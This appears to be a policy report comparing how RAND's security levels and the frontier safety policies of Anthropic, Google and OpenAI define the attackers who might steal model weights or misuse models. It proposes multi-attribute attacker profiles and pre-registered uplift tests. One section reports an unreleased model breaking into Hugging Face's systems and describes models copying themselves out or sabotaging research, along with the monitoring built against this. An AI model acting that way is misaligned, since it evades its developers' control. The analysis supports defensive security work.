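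Nevo and colleagues think they may have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list based on publicly known attacks will miss some methods. The researchers also mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights secretly. A company would have a significantly harder time protecting its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against it.

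The scores date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors. They noted that language models were already automating phishing emails tailored to individual victims. Anyone who uses the scores now should at least revisit those seven.

The experts largely agreed on the first two benchmarks but disagreed about state attackers. Their views ranged from thinking that RAND SL3 is enough against everyone to thinking that no system would be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation.

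The benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that consistently falls short of one probably isn't secure against the matching attackers, but a company that meets every item could still have a fatal gap, such as an extra copy of the weights on a forgotten server. "RAND SL3 compliant" is therefore misleading, and a company would do better to list the measures it has and the attackers it tested them against. Nevo and colleagues also leave open which level a given model needs.

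### Protecting knowledge as well as weights

A thief can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND scheme to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way to train a model or improve it after training, or a cheaper way to run it.

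They kept the five OC categories and defined five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. To avoid confusion, they call the original levels "weight security levels", so WSL3 is RAND's SL3. The insight levels build on the weight levels, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including quizzing employees in conversation, looking over their shoulders, and recruiting or exploiting former staff. The researchers describe the other 38 as inherited from the earlier report, which also has 38 vectors, but the two lists don't match exactly. For example, the new list leaves out password cracking and adds seduction.

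Knowledge is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Insights can also be very small, and participants in the study said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party.

Limits on outgoing data therefore do little to protect training methods. Under a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a terabyte of weights would take centuries, but a description of a new training method might fit into the first hour's allowance many times over. A departing researcher can also still remember the method after the company cancels their login.

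As a result, much weaker attackers become a concern. In the 2024 scores, every form of human intelligence scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. In the newer study, experts rated human intelligence and similar threats as highly feasible for all five categories. The two studies collected their scores differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the change makes sense because an amateur is much more likely to get an employee talking about work at a conference than to persuade one to copy a terabyte of protected data.

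An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model right away, while one who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from it. But an attacker with those resources can use the method for one model after another, and others can sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model.

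The main defense for sensitive research is compartmentalization, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments, so even a spy who gets a job at the company should reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

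The higher levels would also intrude on researchers' lives. The ISL4 benchmark includes strict rules on foreign travel and a requirement to report relationships, and ISL5 includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. The compartments would make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

Only one of the study's twenty experts specialized in AI research, so the group was better able to judge how attackers work than how much these rules would slow a laboratory down. Experts from traditional cybersecurity sometimes doubted that the most elaborate physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals, were worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential against states.

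A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its insights at SL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The company could accurately say that its weights have RAND SL4 protection, but claiming SL4 for the company as a whole would be misleading.

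## Which attackers do AI companies say they defend against?

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards and security each capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

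These policies can describe attackers in two places. A capability threshold may describe people whom the model would make more dangerous, such as a science graduate who wants a biological weapon. A security standard may describe people who might steal the weights. A developer can be much less precise about the second group than the first.

METR describes the security element only as keeping the weights from "unauthorized actors", which could mean anyone from a curious employee to an intelligence service. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ a lot in how much more they specify. They also revise their policies often, and in 2026 Anthropic and Google both replaced the versions METR compared (2.2 and 3.0, respectively).

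### Anthropic's change to the insider rule

Anthropic has published the most explicit list of the three. Its ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that target the company or insiders who can get into the systems that handle the weights.

Before version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic therefore had to plan for an engineer who copied the weights to sell them, and for one whom a foreign state had recruited by fairly simple means. Version 2.2 excluded both kinds of insider.

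Anthropic (2026) lists this as a minor change, and it amended one footnote. But it meant that Claude Opus 4 only had to meet the narrower standard when the company activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

Anthropic justified the change by reviewing the threats that ASL-3 was supposed to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried that many people would get an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak was a more likely cause than theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they didn't add much to the risk. For models that can do AI research, the danger was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

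The argument about numbers works if a dishonest employee keeps the weights, but it is much weaker if the employee publishes them, because a single leak could give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic also can't undo a leak the way it can patch a jailbreak. The company may still be right that a leak is much less likely than a universal jailbreak. That depends on how many employees have access, how closely the company watches them and how much a buyer would pay, but Anthropic doesn't estimate any of these in its explanation.

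The change also makes ASL-3 harder to compare with RAND's scale. RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal gangs, and a system at RAND SL3 should stop both. ASL-3 covers the gangs but only the insiders with the least access, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND SL3.

Anthropic continued to guard against the insiders it excluded. In October 2024, its planned ASL-3 controls included an insider threat program, a requirement that other employees approve access to the weights, and fake model weights that would reveal an intruder who accessed them. These measures may well catch a dishonest engineer, and the exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim they will.

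Who counts as an insider is less clear when the weights are on another company's computers. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, whose technicians may be able to reach the machines that run a model. ASL-3 doesn't cover these technicians if they count as insiders with access to the weights, but its protection against corporate spies should apply if they count as outsiders working for another company.

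Some cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop competing models, so it matters whether an AI developer's threat model treats its provider's staff as insiders. The developer could state whether it does, and which controls still work if one of those staff members is dishonest.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

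Attackers appear mostly in the recommendations:

| What the model can do | Attackers in the recommendation | Recommended security | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons of this kind | Threat actors generally, even well-resourced ones | Roughly RAND SL4 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
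| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, and all insiders | Roughly RAND SL4 | Research into security against the best-resourced attackers; central logs of all critical AI development |

For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security against states but promises only to work toward it. That work consists of what the company calls "moonshot" research projects, which it had launched by April 2026.

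The recommendations become binding in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is the only company that has, or will soon have, a model at the highest threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither condition holds when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when thieves would have the most companies to choose from.

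In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI assesses the rewrite and concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to attacker scope. A company that promises to stop states when it can't is misleading the public, but if it drops the promise, it loses a reason to improve.

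For known weapons, the recommendation is in one respect weaker than what Anthropic already does. It mentions only "opportunistic theft", whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 list includes corporate spies, who choose specific targets.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for more advanced weapons. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The closest equivalent in version 3.4 concerns a well-resourced team, and Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. This description could fit a wealthy sect as well as a state program.

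At the highest threshold, Anthropic's recommendations cover the insiders it excluded in 2025. It recommends that even malicious insiders with the most access should not be significantly better able to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, and cover internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than the public product.

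Anthropic has begun to limit which employees can read its unredacted risk reports. Until July 2026, it had to share them with all regular-clearance employees. It now has to share them with at least 200, partly because the company is growing and some of the material is highly sensitive.

### States as attackers, but only RAND SL4

The security level Anthropic suggests for models that automate research does not match the goal it sets. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that no user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. It suggests this would likely require security roughly in line with RAND SL4. RAND defines SL4 against the standard operations of leading states and reserves SL5 for their top priorities, which would obviously include a model that can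 replace a whole AI laboratory.

Even standard operations may succeed against a system at RAND SL4, which "can likely thwart most" of them. Even if the system had a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is about 65%.

Anthropic adds a condition that could reconcile the two parts, which is that developers should calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If the leading states and their companies had all joined such a regime, the remaining attackers would be weaker, and RAND SL4 might be enough. No such regime exists yet, so the condition seems to require RAND SL5.

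Another possibility is that Anthropic cares about theft only when it makes harm more likely. A state might steal the weights without becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used this reasoning to exclude states from the attackers that ASL-3 must protect against, because a state could probably make the weapons of concern anyway. The same reasoning is much harder to apply to automated research, because Anthropic set this threshold partly out of concern that such models could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, and a state would have a lot to gain from that.

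Anthropic may also have chosen RAND SL4 just because it was realistic, since RAND didn't think its highest level was achievable in 2024. Anthropic gives the level only as a rough estimate, but it asks developers to make the argument about states, so a developer that only reached RAND SL4 would not necessarily have followed the recommendation.

Anthropic has taken a more concrete step against misuse by state attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The goal covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hoped this could help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers with large teams.

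It met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. Hundreds of bounty hunters are a reasonable benchmark for skilled outsiders but a weaker one for a state team, which could work full-time for years and would keep its discoveries secret.

### Google's Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) borrows RAND's security levels and adds one. Google recommends a security level for each "critical capability level", a point at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for the capability levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation.

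This level adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to the RAND SL2 baseline. Google says these measures "may include" a dedicated insider risk team, background checks, checking training data for tampering, and searching for intruders around the clock, so a company could reach the level with a different set. Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures.

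Security Level 2+ adds roughly the attackers in OC3, RAND's category for crime syndicates and insiders, although its name suggests only a slightly better version of RAND SL2. Google doesn't claim that Security Level 2+ would stop these attackers as reliably as RAND SL3 would. The measures added in its description of Level 3 include preventing "unilateral access", so that nobody can reach the weights alone. A company at Level 2+ might therefore vet and monitor its engineers without requiring a colleague to approve what they do. That would deter many insiders, but a determined one might be caught only afterwards.

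Google also suggests exercises that simulate advanced persistent threats, hacking groups that stay inside a network for a long time and often work for states. Practicing against a stronger opponent is sensible, but the level still doesn't cover state attackers.

Google gives a different reason for choosing this level in each area. For models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, it argues that the people who would gain most have low to medium resources and are probably worse at stealing weights than OC3 groups. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's reason for leaving out states, since a skilled gang with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them to someone with that interest. Google itself warns that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

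For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but thinks the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because defenders can automate too and society can adapt after a theft. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and thinks social defenses are viable. In both areas, Google argues that the world could cope with the consequences of a theft, not that a capable thief is unlikely.

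Google recommends higher levels only for AI research. It recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and Level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Google emphasizes that the whole field must adopt Level 4.

It also considers whether its own employees might misuse a model rather than steal it. For the misuse thresholds, it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough for now.

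### When Google can accept less security

Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate on other grounds. For example, the security might match or exceed what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly might outweigh the dangers.

A good reason to consider other models is that an attacker gains little by stealing Google's if anyone can download an equally capable one. Expensive security would then mostly protect Google's investment. Google similarly argues that its recommended security levels have limited social value unless the whole field applies them.

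But the clause about matching others goes further than this argument supports. If two companies each have a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and both protect it at RAND SL2, each could point to the other as a reason not to do more. Yet if nobody has stolen or published either model, the first theft would give an attacker something new. Weak security elsewhere makes extra protection pointless only if attackers can get a comparable model, and the clause doesn't require that.

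Under the clause about open release, deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks means accepting misuse by every kind of attacker, including the groups that Security Level 2+ was supposed to keep out. Google doesn't specify how large the benefits would have to be.

Google can also consider other companies' models when it assesses misuse safeguards. If a comparable public model has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. The assessment can include how often people have tried to misuse such models, so two equally capable models could end up with different safeguards.

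### OpenAI describes its controls, not the thief

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements and described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is fairly specific about who might gain from a model. It sorts models into three risk tiers in every area except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives experts at most minor help. A Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to "novice actors" who want to create a known threat. A Tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with the right equipment, carries out the whole process itself. For cyberattacks, Tier 2 covers models that remove bottlenecks for small organizations, for example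 by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The document has no comparable description of who might steal the weights. OpenAI lists encryption, multifactor login, approval by several people, penetration tests and outside audits. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors them for unusual activity, so it has clearly thought about insiders. But the document doesn't mention a RAND level or specify whether these controls should stop a lone hacker, a criminal gang or a state.

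Several of the same measures appear in RAND's benchmarks, but that overlap isn't enough to assign OpenAI a level. Approval by several people could mean that two engineers must examine every request for the weights, or that a manager clicks a button to approve it. OpenAI's security may be better or worse than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has given critics less detail to object to than Anthropic, which has published exclusions.

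OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links safeguards to a model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the second version, describes two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, if OpenAI releases it, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model that reached Critical.

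This gap became a practical problem in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had Critical cybersecurity abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

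### The developer's own model as the attacker

OpenAI's changes between August and November 2026 mostly dealt with the threat from its own models, a kind of attacker that RAND's categories weren't designed for. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident alongside the Astra results. The company responded by securing its research environments, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research.

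OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's defenses for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and guards against misuse and misbehavior by the model after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, after concluding that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

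These changes clarify what OpenAI expects from its own models, but not which human thieves it plans for. Some of the controls should help against both. For instance, the Frontier Governance Framework already restricted outgoing connections from the environments where models run, which hinders a thief as well as a model that tries to escape. Monitoring a model's reasoning, however, does little against a bribed engineer.

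The other two companies also treat models as possible attackers. Anthropic plans to search its development logs for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. Google points out that securing the weights also protects against a model that tries to copy itself out. It acknowledges that RAND didn't design its levels for this area, but uses them because it knows of no more useful reference.

Scales that rank attackers by people and money don't fit an AI model well. A model may start with more access than most employees, and running more copies of it costs far less than hiring more hackers. A company could therefore be well protected against every human attacker on its list and still have a serious gap in its defenses against its own model.

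### What "novice" and "well-resourced" mean

The companies use similar words for attackers but define them differently. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A physics graduate who wants to make a biological weapon fits Anthropic's description but might not have a "relevant" background under OpenAI's. Neither company sets a spending limit, whereas Clymer and colleagues set one of $30,000.

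"Well-resourced" is even looser. Anthropic illustrates it with a program that has millions of dollars, while Google gives no figure when it describes the outsiders that Security Level 2+ addresses. A criminal group that spent $2 million and used thirty hackers to steal a model would seem to fit Google's description, because it isn't a state and most people would call it well-resourced. On RAND's scale, the group would exceed the limits of OC3, and stopping it could take RAND SL4. A reader can't tell whether Google intends Security Level 2+, which it ranks below Level 3, to stop such a group.

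Anthropic's figure isn't directly comparable with RAND's either, because it is the budget for a weapons program, while RAND's budgets each cover a single attack on an AI company. A sect with $5 million for a biological weapon might spend only a small part of it on stealing a model.

The companies also measure a model's help against different starting points. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could seem to help a novice more under OpenAI's or Google's comparison than under Anthropic's, because a 2023 chatbot already gives some help.

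Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by adding a rough budget, team size and length of time to each attacker description, as RAND does. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but security teams could design tests around them, and outsiders could use them to compare companies.

The table lists the attackers that each company had named by late 2026.

| Developer and policy | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Date |
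|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security | Hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, insiders without access to the systems that handle the weights | States that target the company; insiders with that access; insiders working for a state | May 2025; still the baseline in version 3.4 |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry | Individuals and small teams at the lowest threshold; top-tier states and all insiders at the highest | Members of a credible safety regime, as threats to each other's weights | July 2026 |
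| Google, Security Level 2+ | Insiders; well-resourced outsiders that are not states | States, by implication | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Insiders, as a threat to security; novices, experts and small organizations, as people a model might help | None stated | May 2026 |

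## Can one scale describe all attackers?

Company policies mostly rank attackers from weak to strong, as RAND does. Such a ranking assumes, often wrongly, that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. Suppose a biologist knows how to grow a virus but can't program, a skilled hacker knows no biology, and an employee is mediocre at both but can log in to the servers that hold the model's weights. The hacker is most likely to get past a filter, the biologist to make use of the model's answers, and the employee to steal the weights.

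Industrial security has the same problem. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) gives each attacker on a control system six properties: access, finances, knowledge, manpower, motivation and tools. In its example, the insider has no more money than an ordinary user and a thousandth as much as a state. But the insider scores 7 out of 10 for knowledge, compared with 5 for a cybercriminal, and is already on site. The numbers are only illustrative, but no single ranking of these attackers would hold for all six properties.

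A single label is also easy to inflate. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* notes that the British phone company TalkTalk called a 2015 hack of its sales site "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating its breaches that year arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Victims have reasons to exaggerate, since customers and insurers are more forgiving if nobody could have stopped the attack. The paper recommends assessing several things separately, such as how well hackers hide their operations, how fast they work and how many mistakes they make.

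### RAND's mixed category

OC3 is a good test of whether one scale can describe all attackers, because it puts crime syndicates and insiders together. RAND groups the two by the cost of stopping them, not by their abilities, and its benchmark for RAND SL3 includes all the measures against either. A company that adopts the full benchmark doesn't have to decide whether a syndicate or an insider is the stronger attacker.

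Progress on either list also helps with the other. Hackers often take over an employee's laptop or pose as staff, so limiting what employees can do with the weights also limits those hackers.

A combined list of measures works less well for a company that has completed only part of it. A company with every measure against outsiders but no insider program doesn't meet the benchmark for RAND SL3, even though it may be able to stop a criminal gang. Its level understates its protection against outsiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is hard to place for the same reason. RAND advises readers to find the category that best fits the attacker they have in mind and adapt their security where that attacker differs from it.

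A bigger limitation is that combining attacker types works for planning defenses but not for measuring uplift. A company can prepare for both kinds of thief at once because adding a second lock doesn't weaken the first. But a model may add almost nothing to what expert virologists can do while helping a beginner a lot. Testing only the most capable attackers, which is usually enough for theft, therefore doesn't show how much the model helps less capable ones.

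### Six attributes instead of one

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with its own tiers. Three come from RAND's definitions, which combine organization, money and time into one category. Zhang separates these three and adds knowledge of the field used to cause harm, which someone stealing model weights doesn't need.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Number of tiers | Basis for the tiers |
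|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | 5 | STIX skill levels; AI courses |
| Domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | 5 | Research on how people acquire skills, and on know-how in weapons programs |
| Organization | One to four people who do everything | An institution with 100 or more members | 5 | A model of terrorist groups, applied to 254 cases |
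| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 4 | Whether attackers can get restricted equipment, control it and run it at scale |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 5 | Costs of past attacks, including 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 5 | Planning times in 272 American terrorism cases; how long hackers stay in a network before detection |

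STIX is a standard language for sharing information about cyber threats. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2021) has seven levels of skill:

- **None:** runs tools without understanding them
- **Minimal:** uses well-known scripts
- **Intermediate:** uses attack toolkits competently
- **Advanced:** writes new tools, but only for publicly known flaws
- **Expert:** also attacks unknown flaws
- **Innovator:** works in a well-funded team that discovers flaws and invents techniques
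- **Strategic:** a state that plants flaws in products before they reach the customer

OASIS Open separates skill from resources because a brilliant hacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. It treats "insider" as a type of attacker, not a level, and one person can be both a disgruntled insider and a spy. But the top two skill levels require a funded team or a state, so a brilliant hacker working alone with no money couldn't be rated an "innovator".

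Zhang reduces the seven levels to five and applies them to AI. Attackers in the second tier run their own copy of a model, those in the third build tools and automated workflows around models, and those in the fourth alter the weights. The scale suits open-weight models, Zhang's main concern, because anyone can retrain them, but it suits chatbots less well. Even the most skilled jailbreaker could be placed in the lowest tier for only typing prompts, so a developer testing a filter should grade skill at evasion separately.

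Access to the target is also missing from the list. Zhang's second infrastructure tier covers anyone with restricted or institutional resources, so it could include both a student with a key to a university laboratory and an engineer with access to the model's weights. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) makes access one of its four dimensions, alongside knowledge, resources and how specific a result the attacker wants. Access should probably be a seventh attribute for closed models, but Zhang's omission matters little for open-weight models, since everyone has the same access to them.

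The evidence supports some tiers better than others. Nearly all of the 40 European plots cost less than $50,000, so the upper money tiers are based on a few expensive cases. The time tiers combine terrorism data, which cover preparation before an attack, with hacking data, which start once the attacker is inside. Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

### Two attackers and two tests

Zhang works through two examples, a radicalized graduate researcher and a small criminal group. Neither is clearly the stronger attacker.

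| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Little experience beyond consumer chatbots | Builds tools and workflows around models |
| Domain knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology | Understands hacking concepts but knows little about the target |
| Organization | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | Rented infrastructure and commercial attack tools |
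| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

Zhang's codes don't always match the descriptions. Zhang codes the researcher as able to run their own model, and the group as owning infrastructure that it rents. If the person who designed the tiers can misapply them, two companies could easily code the same attacker differently. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria, but a better test would be having several people code the same attackers independently.

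Each profile needs different testers. To stand in for the researcher, Zhang suggests people with a PhD or postdoctoral experience, because a second-year undergraduate would get stuck on steps the researcher finds easy. A developer that tests the model without human participants can give it the results of those steps as hints. For the criminal group, the testers should be reasonably competent with computers but unfamiliar with the target, since the test is meant to measure whether the model can provide the knowledge they lack.

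The tasks differ too. The researcher already has most of the textbook knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model helps with planning and logistics. The test for the group should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets the group carry out particular attacks with less expertise.

Deciding how many attempts to allow is harder. Evaluators often report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts would better reflect an attacker's time and money. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 14% with 5 attempts (1 − 0.97⁵) and about 95% with 100 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

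Money hardly limits how many short answers an attacker can generate. Zhang cites a price of $3 for a million tokens (about 750,000 words) of output from one open-weight model, so 100 answers of 7,500 words each would cost about $3, which even the researcher can afford. The main limit is checking which answer is right. The criminal group can often run an attack on a copy of the target's software and see at once whether it works, so 100 or even 1,000 attempts are realistic. The researcher may need weeks in the laboratory to check one answer, so even an estimate of 5 attempts may be too high.

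Money matters more when the model works on a long task by itself. Zhang cites an AI Security Institute finding that models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, and that earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do. A test for the criminal group should therefore have a realistic budget and let several testers divide the work.

The researcher needs a longer test instead. A two-day trial, like the one Anthropic ran for biological weapons, covers only a small part of a project that could last six months. Testers also need time to get used to the setup, or the trial will partly measure their confusion.

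The choice of tools should account for what the model can do for the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that many advanced biological tools require both biological and computing expertise. The researcher has only the biological expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can handle the initial interactions with such tools. A test that gave the researcher only a chat window could miss this help. The profile should describe the attacker before the model helps, and the test should include any agents that the attacker could realistically use.

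### Choosing the attacker before the test

Zhang wants AI developers to choose their attacker profiles in advance, for the same reason that medical researchers often write down how they will analyze a trial before they see the results. Without such a plan, researchers could measure many outcomes and report the most flattering one. In the example above, a developer that ran 100 attempts could truthfully report either 14% or 95%, depending on which attacker it chose afterwards.

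Under Zhang's proposal, a developer's frontier safety policy would describe each attacker by all six attributes. The documentation for each new model would explain how every test reflected those attributes. An outside auditor would check both documents, and a public registry would record the attacker profiles before the test results were known, much as economists register their trials.

A registry would also make results easier to compare. If two companies both report "little uplift for novices" but one tested undergraduates for two days and the other tested laboratory technicians for a month, they haven't measured the same thing. The companies would need to describe attackers in the same terms, but they could still disagree about which ones matter.

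Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. The developer could register a test that assumes a novice attacker with one free hour, run it as planned and get a reassuring result. Critics could at least see the choice and object. A public registry might also show attackers which profiles nobody has tested. Zhang would redact some dangerous details, but the registry is meant to show where the gaps are, so the conflict would remain.

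### The case for a single scale

Five of the six attributes have five tiers and the other has four, which makes 5⁵ × 4, or 12,500, possible attackers, too many for any company to run a human trial for each.

A developer can reduce the number of combinations to consider. Some make little sense, such as an institution with hundreds of members that spends $500 over an afternoon. Zhang also allows ranges, so one profile can cover every attacker who has up to a month. In tests of theft or evasion, a safeguard that stops one attacker should usually stop anyone who is weaker on every attribute, so the developer can concentrate on the strongest combinations. This reasoning doesn't apply to uplift, but a developer can still choose a few contrasting profiles, as the industrial framework does with its six.

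A more lasting advantage of a single scale is that it helps people set requirements. RAND considers some ranking of attackers necessary because companies and policymakers want to require more security as models become more capable. "Protect this model against OC3" is a usable instruction, and RAND lists measures to go with it. A security team can't work out what to buy from a list of six tiers, and often can't rank two such lists. A single scale is also much easier to explain to a legislator or a company's board.

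The single scale works better for weight security, where a company must keep out many kinds of thief at once and can combine its defenses. Profiles are more useful for testing misuse, because the result depends on what a particular attacker lacks and whether the model provides it. A company can also use the scale as shorthand and state any exceptions. For example, a policy could specify "OC3, except employees who can already reach the weights" to identify the most important gap.

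## Which tier should a safeguard be judged against?

After describing several attackers, a developer still has to decide which of them a safeguard must stop. There are serious arguments for judging it against novices, small skilled teams or states.

### Novices, small teams or states

The case for judging safeguards against novices is that there are many of them and they have the most to learn. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. They tested people with a little relevant training, which for biology meant at least one college-level course but no completed degree. They excluded people with no training, who they think couldn't act on a model's instructions.

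Gupta and colleagues also left out experts, because experts could plan an attack without the model and so aren't the people it newly enables. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a model creates new attackers. Their other argument, that including experts would inflate the measured effect, is less convincing, because a control group of equally skilled experts without the model would correct for that.

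Small competent teams are dangerous because they know enough biology to act on a model's answers, have somebody who can get past a filter, and still lack knowledge that the model could supply. A novice often can't do much with the answers, and a state can hire people who already know them.

The argument for judging safeguards against states is that states could do the most damage and are the most likely to steal model weights, a theft the developer can't undo. Anthropic's recommendations move toward this position as models improve, from small teams of attackers to teams backed by states. The main objection is that few states would try, and those that did would already have most of what they need.

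### Multiplying it out

All three arguments rely on different parts of the same calculation:

risk from a tier = number who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success × loss if they succeed

The added chance of success is uplift expressed as a difference, meaning the chance with the model minus the chance without it.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Every successful attack is assumed to do the same damage, counted as 1, so the results are the expected number of extra attacks over some period.

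| Attackers | Number who try | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Added chance of success | Risk | Risk with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Small teams | 20 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
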